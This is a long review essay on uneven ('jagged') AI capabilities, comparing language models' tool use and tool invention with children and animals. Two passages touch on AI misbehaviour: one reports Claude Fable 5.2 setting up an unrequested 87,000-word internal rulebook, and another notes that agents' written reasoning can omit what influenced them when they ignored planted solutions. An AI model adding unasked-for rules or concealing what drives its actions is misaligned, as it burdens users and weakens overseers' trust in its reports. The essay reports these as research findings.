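The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models for the long-division test. Reasoning might have led the models to try more tools, or it might have improved their division and made tools even less necessary. Studies of other tasks suggest that reasoning can change such results considerably. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger model still clearly did worse in about a quarter of the cases, but it did better in 101.

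### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Performance that gets worse as models get larger is called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking based on its expected value, not whether it won. The model first sees misleading examples with correct answers, then a bet that had a positive expected value but lost, or a negative one but won. Small models performed at chance, and larger models did worse.

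Inverse scaling is an exception to the usual pattern. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it in 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in standard benchmarks, depending on the benchmark. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) recounts that researchers documented inverse scaling on several tasks in 2023, but that others showed the same year that performance on many such tasks recovered in still larger models. This is called U-shaped scaling because performance falls and then rises as models get larger.

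Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conjecture that recognition will also follow a U shape. With the hint, Qwen3.5's recognition fell from 0.42 to 0.24 and then rose to 0.60, which partly supports this. But the rise depends on a single model, and no family recovered at its largest size under the original prompt. Larger models may explore more only when given the hint, in which case recognition without it would stay low. They might also become so good at solving problems directly that they never need the tool.

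It is also debatable whether lower recognition counts as worse performance. *Is Capability a Liability?* found that the same language-model forecasts of uncertain quantities could appear to improve or worsen as models became more capable, depending on the scoring rule. Similarly, in the long-division test, larger Qwen3.5 models did better if the aim was to solve the problem and worse if it was to try the tools. In the two older families, though, the largest models did worse by both measures.

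### Agents that ignore the answer

No independent group appears to have repeated the Lomekwi experiments. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, in which the researchers placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In some tasks the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In others it was a command documented as returning the full solution.

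The agents usually found the solutions but often didn't use them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they came across the solution in 79–81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. The difference was largest on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks such as managing email, where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation for the command in 98% of attempts but used the command in only 0.5%.

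This failure differs from not building a machine, because the solution already existed and was clearly labeled. The agents also had much to gain from looking at it, which avoids one of the problems with the long-division test. By itself, gpt-oss-120b solved only 40–46% of the original tasks. On Terminal-Bench, adding the solutions raised its success rate from 44.5% to 55.9%, although using them every time would have raised it far more.

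More reasoning helped on some tasks. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from low to high, the share of Terminal-Bench attempts in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37%. Among attempts in which it had seen the solution, the share rose from 18% to 46%, so the increase did not come only from finding the solution more often. This strengthens the objection that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues might have obtained different results with reasoning switched on. On AppWorld, however, the model almost never used the solution at any level of reasoning.

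When Engländer and colleagues added a standard file-editing tool to the basic command line, agents completed more software tasks but became less likely to use a solution they had seen. The researchers suggest that models learn set ways of using particular tools in training, then follow these without examining their surroundings. They also tried three kinds of additional training to make agents use unexpected information, but none worked.

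The agents may instead have avoided the solutions because they saw using them as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in attempts where they saw the solution but did not use it. The agents generally did not mention the solution in that reasoning. They also did much better when the researchers put the solution directly in the user's request. These results make deliberate avoidance less likely but do not rule it out, because a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its behavior, and putting the solution in the user's request implies permission to use it.

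Training may also discourage exploration more generally. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) argues that developers typically optimize agents to complete a task in as few steps as possible, so the agents learn little about their surroundings. The prompts in the Lomekwi experiments, which asked for few actions and brief thinking, would also have discouraged exploration. But *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which let agents explore freely before giving them a task, warns that shallow or repetitive exploration can leave an agent with distracting information and no useful guidance.

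### Models that call tools too often

When models know what a tool does, they often make the opposite mistake and call it unnecessarily. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models tasks that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models could have done without tools. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on both the easy tasks and the hard ones, where they needed the tools.

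A model that calls a calculator for easy sums is not generally reluctant to use tools. It is therefore more likely that Qwen3.5 27B didn't try the unexplained tools because it had no reason to expect anything useful from them. Using a documented tool and investigating an unknown one appear to be quite different tendencies, although these studies tested different models.

Whether a model needs a tool also depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models attempt each problem ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary only if the model was right every time. When they then gave the models a calculator for arithmetic, 26.5% to 54.0% of the models' decisions about whether to use it were wrong.

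The models erred in both directions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38% of problems and failed to call it when necessary in 4%. Llama-3.2-3B called it unnecessarily in 15% and failed to call it when necessary in 39%. By this standard, Qwen3.5 27B was often right not to look for help with long division, while Qwen3 32B was always wrong not to.

Models may have information about whether they need a tool and fail to act on it. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Given one problem that the model could solve alone and one that it could not, the classifier would rank them correctly 89–96% of the time. Cheng and colleagues used a similar method and concluded that most wrong decisions arose between this internal signal and the model's action. But the signal might only reflect how hard a problem looks. For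 example, very long numbers make a calculation harder, and a classifier could detect them even if the model did not represent its own limits.

Models can also recognize that they don't need tools and still use them. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, partly on tasks such as translation that a language model can do without tools. Asked which tools it needed for these tasks, GPT-5 correctly answered "none" 94% of the time, but it did them without tools only 59% of the time. For the newer GPT-5.5, the figures were 68% and 33%. Reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized more often that it needed no tools (45% of the time, versus 29% without reasoning) but did the tasks without them less often (14% versus 23%).

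*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) attributes part of this overuse to models underestimating what they know. It found that using tools lowered performance on questions a model could nearly always answer alone. Such underestimation is the reverse of the overconfidence that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues propose, so neither explains all the results.

Building a tool does not always help, especially if the model is strong. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) studied agents doing tasks on websites with tools written by other models. Only the weakest model, GPT-5-nano, benefited consistently. GPT-5-mini gained reliably only when the much stronger GPT-5 had made the tools. Live-SWE-agent, by contrast, improved the results of strong models on software problems, so the value of making a tool depends on the task as well as the model. Rarely building tools is evidence of a weakness only when a tool would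 have helped and the agent had enough information to suspect that it would.

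## How uneven are AI capabilities, and what else could explain it?

Reports of uneven AI ability extend well beyond tool use. In a 2023 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants realistic tasks to do with AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) reports that the AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier". Because the experiment measured people working with AI, the bad results may partly reflect consultants trusting answers they should have checked.

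Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor and co-author of the study, told the company Sana Labs that AI is unexpectedly good at some things and unexpectedly bad at others, and that this changes over time. His interviewer pointed out that models were good enough to win gold at mathematics Olympiads before OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry".

Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell contrasts AI systems with people, whose skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things. She describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average.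 The total is 190 regardless of their size. All the models did substantially worse on problems with such details.

Some apparent jaggedness may come from tests that produce misleadingly high scores. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training stopped, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. A network that classified skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler. Researchers who study babies and animals spend years learning to design controls against such errors, and Mitchell argues that AI researchers have not generally adopted these methods.

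### Measuring the unevenness

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities are adapted from a theory that psychologists developed by analyzing human test scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
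|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Progress was also uneven, with GPT-5 scoring higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three. These scores are from October 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it does not measure how far a model exceeds that level. Tool invention is not one of the abilities. The closest item is producing several solutions to a practical problem, which counts towards memory retrieval.

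This profile compares abilities as different as mathematics and hearing, so detecting uneven performance on closely related tasks needs a finer comparison. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) compares general creativity with scientific creativity in 30 versions of 19 models. Each model had to give one idea after another, such as experiments to detect a new fundamental force, until an idea was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. General and scientific scores correlated at 0.76, but the models' rankings differed. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions, while OpenAI's improved more on the general ones.

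Mathur and colleagues also found that the number of ideas varied more from question to question in stronger models. They interpret this as jaggedness, but it may partly result from the scoring. A count of ideas cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so weak models' counts bunch together near zero, while strong models' counts have more room to vary.

The same task can also be easy for a model in one format and hard in another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. The models could see a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when the record was in images and 0.99 when text was added, although the text contained no new information. Eleven people who also had the record averaged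 0.98.

A model's performance can be uneven even when the task stays the same. On the easy image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

### What Claude Fable 5.2 could and could not do

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), published the same day, described tests Mollick had run before the launch. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there.

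In one test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the key colors and detect input from the controls, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. This is an impressive new use for an existing device, although Mollick supplied the idea.

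Mollick also told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and some of the infrastructure the business relied on did not yet exist.

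The weaknesses were clearest when Mollick asked for a website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was good, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

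*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes another of Mollick's tests. Fable 5.2 directed a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Mollick then told it to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. It set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules, which he had not asked for, and the number of new worlds fell, as he had asked, from hundreds a day to about a dozen.

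One user ran these tests on tasks he chose, with no comparison group of human experts, so they are better evidence of what Fable 5.2 could do than of how often it failed. They suggest that the weak points had moved since GPT-4. Mollick writes that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe.

### Uneven training data and rewards

A simple explanation for jaggedness is that models do well where they have had a lot of training and badly where they have had little. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrated this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on solutions to a million randomly scrambled puzzles. It then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new puzzles but failed one that was a single move from solved. Given a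 finished puzzle, it made unnecessary moves and then an illegal one. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

The easy puzzles were hard for the model because they were rare. Only about one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained none. Each training solution did pass through a nearly finished board, but only after a long list of moves. The model had learned to finish a puzzle from such a board when those moves came before it, but not when the puzzle started there.

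Training rewards can also be uneven. After learning from text, many models are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* argues that this makes models' abilities "spike" in and around those areas. The explanation fits Mollick's results, because a program can test whether a game runs but not whether a website is joyless. However, fitting results that are already known is weak evidence for an explanation, and outsiders do not know what Anthropic rewarded.

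### Missing training signals

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that some abilities are hard to learn from any amount of ordinary text, because text seldom records how people checked their work, changed their minds or came to an insight. They list metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and social reasoning among the abilities models are likely to lack as a result. Published benchmarks rarely test these abilities, so developers may not detect the weakness.

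Mineault and colleagues' main example is a web application for practicing chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could not reliably build it from a single prompt. The models wrote competent code for the board and the movable pieces, but often included invalid positions. Claude Code had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it kept repeating a bad strategy instead of using the library. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to poor metacognition and flexibility. Fable 5.2's failure to notice the faults in its own website looks similar.

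Mineault and colleagues also examine how success rates fall as tasks get longer. They compare the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with the length it completes half the time. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the first length would be about 0.32 times the second. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, this ratio has stayed at about 0.2, even though the length of task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio for people is 0.04. A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls more as work goes on, and Mineault and colleagues attribute people's low ratio to their ability to learn and recover from mistakes.

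That interpretation is uncertain, because jaggedness alone could lower the ratio. If a model handles some tasks well and not others, it would tend to fail early on the others, so the tasks still in progress would mostly be ones it handles well. The risk of failure would then seem to fall over time, even if the model never corrected a mistake.

Mineault and colleagues propose training AI models on eye movements, people's spoken reasoning, brain recordings and the output of cognitive models. Some experiments have improved models by training them on brain data, but it is still unknown whether this would make the capabilities of general-purpose models less uneven.

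### Intermediate steps learned imperfectly

A model may also be unreliable because it has only partly learned a step its answer depends on. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this in small networks with about 40,000 parameters, using a task in which every correct answer is known.

In each round, the network receives four weights distributed among five slots. A hidden switch turns on if the total in slot 1 is at least 2, turns off if it is at most 1, and otherwise stays unchanged. The network must predict whether the next total in slot 1 will be low, medium or high. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. To predict well, the network must determine whether the current total is low, medium or high and keep track of the switch, but Tsiokos trained it only on the final prediction.

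After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from the network's internal activity 97–98% of the time. For the other four slots, which do not affect the answer, the classifier's accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after. The network had learned the part of the intermediate step that it needed, but not perfectly. Its average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences its predictions were about as wrong as if it had the switch in the wrong position.

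In a later experiment, Tsiokos checked which boards three such networks misread. Of 473 misreads, 433 were on boards whose slot 1 total was within a twelfth of a cutoff, although only 4% of boards are that close. Training on more boards with totals at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the problem.

Tsiokos then tested other causes while keeping the training data the same:

- **Access.** Networks that Tsiokos also trained to output the totals got most of them right, but did not necessarily use them in their predictions. Feeding the totals into the prediction reduced misreads by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
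- **Format.** Networks that received the exact totals misread 0 to 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 when the total was a single number on a scale.
- **Forgetting.** Networks that computed the totals perfectly on 1,555 test sequences lost much of this ability after a single training step on the prediction alone. In three runs, they still got 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences right.

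So gaps in the data cannot be the whole explanation, at least in this task. The access result resembles GPT-3.5's failure to use information it had about swimming caps. But a language model is vastly larger and is trained on far more varied data, so it is unknown whether the same causes matter there. Even with perfect totals, some of Tsiokos's networks made errors he could not explain.

### Gaps between what a model knows

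Gans's model describes how a user experiences gaps in an AI's knowledge. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points and must estimate the rest. Between two known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at *x* is (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*). This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and its peak is higher when the gap is wider.

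Users spend more time in wide gaps than the average gap length suggests. Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans. Averaged over the distance walked, the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap a task falls in is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

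Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but a person crossing the bridge still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans sees this as a reason surprising failures persist as models improve. But the failures do get smaller. A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 meters is safe everywhere on the improved bridge. Similarly, a model can remain jagged relative to its own average after it has become reliable enough for a particular job.

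The lesson for benchmarks also depends on their mix of tasks. A benchmark with the same mix as users' own tasks would measure the 6.8 meters that users experience. The average is misleading only if the benchmark gives too little weight to the sparse areas. The model also assumes that the gaps exist and does not explain why they occur where they do, so it complements the explanations based on training.

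### Scores that rise together

Despite this evidence of unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago and called the shared element *g*, or general intelligence. One way to measure its strength is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In human tests, this combination, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). That paper, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability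 + Claudiness* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) all apply the method to AI models.

| Analysis | Data | Variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks, July 2026 | 79% |

The differences between these figures mean little because the analyses used different benchmarks and models, but all three found one dominant component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly found that a single capability number for each model predicts its benchmark scores well, although some models specialize.

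Much of the agreement may reflect progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu then adjusted every score for release date and repeated a version of the analysis that looks only at variation the benchmarks share. The general factor remained dominant, though its share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of that fall is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

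The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure depends on four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

Smaller patterns remain after accounting for the general factor. Epoch AI's second component separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it and OpenAI models lowest. The component was only borderline significant. Zhu found stronger evidence of such patterns by predicting models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their scores on other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was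 unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

### How both can be true

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can exist alongside jaggedness, which is how much one model's performance varies between tasks. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on one test, and 5, 10 and 15 on another. The scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation between the models, yet the best model does very well on the first test and very badly on the second. Correlations also won't reveal a weakness that every model has to the same degree.

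Average scores also hide severe failures on narrow sets of problems. Bhatia's model would score 99.9% on a benchmark of random 15-puzzles, because the benchmark would almost never include the easy ones it fails. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, but their own tests showed large differences between performance on text and on images.

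A strong general factor is evidence against one kind of unevenness, in which the ranking of models often changes from one task to another. "Claudiness" is a mild example of this kind of unevenness.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the general factor alone can't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

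A skill that developers have not worked on should improve along with everything else in the deep world, but may lag behind in the contingent world. To tell which world we are in, Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they have not trained on, and a test of tool invention might qualify. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

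## Does the gap between using and inventing tools explain uneven AI?

Comparing language models to children is attractive because, for both, a single success rate can obscure several separate steps, and a little help can turn failure into success. But there are also large differences, some of which change what a low score means.

| | Animals | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Bend a wire to lift a basket | Bend a pipe cleaner to lift a bucket | Combine unexplained parts or try unexplained tools |
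| Effect of help | Few cockatoos made a hook even after using one | Most make a hook after a demonstration | Large models search when told that one tool works |
| Effect of growth | Too few animals to tell | Hook-making improves with age | Recognition tended to fall with size |
| Success without the new tool | Betty and Abel each managed it once with a straight wire | Some drag the bucket out | Larger models often do the division by hand |
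| Hidden experience | Habits from the wild | Play with similar materials | Training data |

### Separate steps and useful hints

Neldner and colleagues recorded separately whether each child picked up the tool, used it correctly and got the reward with it. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues later scored AI agents' steps separately in much the same way. Between the ages of two and five, the odds of getting the reward with the tool rose by about 60% a year, but age had no detectable effect on whether children picked up the tool or used it correctly. Older children were probably just better at handling the tool, though the rewards alone might have suggested that they were better at thinking of uses for it. Success rates were similarly misleading in the locked-door game, where larger models generally won more often, although some built the machine less often.

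The similarity between the hints is weaker. A demonstration shows a child the answer, whereas Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues told the models only that one of the tools worked. That was enough to make the largest models search. The nearest equivalent for a child is an instruction to make something, which Cutting and colleagues found did not help. Children who fail seem to lack the idea of a hook, whereas the models could already see the tools but lacked a reason to try them.

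### Is a larger model like an older child?

Children get better at making hooks as they grow, while recognition tended to fall as models got larger. Model size is a poor stand-in for age, so this objection to the analogy is weaker than it seems. Models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters are separate networks rather than one network at different stages of development. Testing a single model at successive points in its training would be a closer comparison to a child growing up, but the Lomekwi experiments did not include this.

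Children don't get better at every kind of discovery as they grow up, either. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview recorded in October 2025, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that young children are better than scientists at solving problems with unusual outcomes. Scientists have more experience and therefore stronger expectations, so they reasonably want more evidence before changing their minds. Gopnik compares development to simulated annealing, a computer science method that starts with wildly different solutions and gradually narrows to small adjustments. She also argues that the skills needed to reach a particular goal are in tension with those needed to explore.

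On this view, falling recognition looks more like the narrowing that comes with expertise than a failure to mature. But the parallel is loose, because the smallest Qwen3.5 model tried the tools out of necessity rather than playfulness, and Qwen3 32B largely left them unused even though it was not especially good at division.

The instructions also matter. Gopnik describes her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado, banging it and turning it over in ways that often got him nothing to eat. Nobody had told him to use as few moves as possible, whereas the models in the Lomekwi experiments were told to be efficient.

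### Other ways to succeed

A large model may still get the right answer without using the tools, but a child usually doesn't get the sticker without inventing a hook.

In Neldner and colleagues' games, 13% of the Australian children and 10% of the Bushman children got a reward by a different method, such as using their hands or forcing the box apart. Age made no difference to how often they did this, but they did it more in the games based on rarer ape behaviors, where it was harder to see what the tool was for. Children therefore seem to turn to other methods when they can't see how to use the tool, whereas Qwen3.5 models relied on long division more as they got better at it.

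### Objects that look like nothing

Another difference is that children can see and handle the objects. In one of Neldner and colleagues' games, the stick was tapered and the box had a visible hole of the right size, which made it easy to guess that the stick was a lever. Such clues were often clear in the games based on common ape behaviors, and children used the tool correctly in 74% of trials in those games, compared with 64% in the others.

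In Lomekwi, a shard named "k" has no shape or stiffness to suggest that it will combine with "x". An agent can only find out by trying, so the game mainly tests whether it will experiment. Children who fail the hook task, by contrast, don't work out what a familiar material could become. The object-repurposing tests are closer to the hook task, and by 2024 GPT-4o was about as good as adults on the clearest of them. A model could therefore do well on those tests and badly on Lomekwi.

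### Does the cited evidence support the claim about children?

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues state that children reliably use a demonstrated tool years before they can invent an equivalent one. They cite Neldner and colleagues for this, but that study can't show it.

To measure such a delay, researchers have to compare children who have seen a demonstration with those who have not. Neldner and colleagues had no demonstration condition. They put a suitable tool next to each box and let the child try. If time ran out, the experimenter used the tool to get the sticker out and gave the sticker to the child, but the child did not get another turn.

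If anything, the results suggest the opposite. Neldner and colleagues concluded that children can invent uses for tools from the age of two or three, and that what improved later was their ability to carry out the idea. Only five of the 151 children were two years old, so the evidence for the youngest is thin. The games also supplied the tool, so they provide little evidence about when children begin to make their own tools.

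The claim is right for the hook task, where children can copy a hook several years before most of them can invent one. Studies by Beck and colleagues would have supported it. The mistake matters because it turns a finding about one difficult kind of invention into a general rule that use comes first. Very young children can invent simple uses for a tool in front of them, so invention doesn't begin at a single age, and there is no reason to expect it to begin at a single model size.

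### Unknown repertoires and unknown training data

An apparent invention may be a familiar routine. Betty the crow may already have had a habit of bending materials in the wild, and a model may reproduce a solution from its training data.

One remedy is to make the task unfamiliar. Neldner and colleagues' games imitated the way apes get food because children were unlikely to have met such problems in everyday life. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues renamed every object. Neither precaution makes the task completely unfamiliar. Some of the children's games used materials that many Australian children already knew. Renaming the objects stops a model from recalling a particular recipe, but it can still recognize the type of game. Many computer games have players collect and combine parts, so a model that combines "k" with "x" may be applying an old routine to new materials, as Betty may have done.

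Another remedy, the two-child standard used in these games, works for children but not for copies of a model. It is based on the idea that two children are unlikely to both use a tool correctly by chance, and the children had at least partly separate histories. Ten thousand copies of one model all have the same training, so their agreement could come from a single document in that training.

One advantage of studying models is that a researcher can train a small one from scratch on known data, as Bhatia did with sliding puzzles. This is like hand-rearing a bird and recording everything it sees. It is not practical for the largest models, and even their developers can be unsure what influenced them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about fluids, shortly after two mathematicians had used its products on closely related problems. OpenAI's *On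 the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was released. The company considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Hidden experience explains success much better than it explains failure. If the training data included many games about combining parts, it is more surprising that some large models rarely combined the shards.

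### The view that models transmit knowledge

Gopnik has a broader argument for why models might be good at using tools and bad at inventing them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should think of a large model as a technology that lets them use what others have learned, like writing, printing and libraries, and not primarily as an intelligent agent. They also compare models with bureaucracies and with markets, where prices summarize what a great many people know and want.

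Yiu and colleagues, who ran the experiment on drawing a circle without a compass, apply this view to tools. They call models "efficient and powerful imitation engines" and distinguish imitation from innovation, which requires discovering something new about the world. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik said in a Los Angeles talk that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it.

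"Terrible" is too strong even for her own experiment. It fits the lowest-scoring model, but GPT-4 came fairly close to the children.

Even if models are made from human knowledge, they could still produce something new. In the same talk, Gopnik compared them to the folktale of stone soup, in which travelers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply all the food. She accepts that the soup is richer than any villager could have made alone. Farrell and colleagues likewise say that markets and bureaucracies produce summaries that go beyond what individuals know. Models could therefore be cultural technologies even if they sometimes innovate.

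Gopnik's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that newer models reason through problems step by step and can prove theorems. Gopnik replied that the text they learn from includes the steps people took to solve earlier problems, so models can pick up a pattern of reasoning and reproduce it elsewhere. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew about the world.

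### New mathematics in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smoothly moving fluid could develop a singularity, a point where the equations give speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

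The proof relied heavily on earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who created singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. Each solution needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the result did not meet the conditions of the prize problem. The AI completed the remaining step by finding a sequence that produced both a singularity and a smooth force.

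A mathematical technique is loosely a tool, and here the agents adapted one that did not quite work. Laumer and colleagues define innovation in animals to include adapting an old tool to a new purpose. The agents also had not seen a solution, since none was known.

The agents had a lot of guidance. OpenAI staff chose the problem and told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove it. They also set easier problems, including a related one about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to join them. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best insights between them. Those insights came from the agents' own work, so sharing them was not like showing a child a finished hook,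 but people made many of the decisions about where to search.

Anthropic describes a case with less guidance. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the problem, but did not prove the hypothesis. His later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

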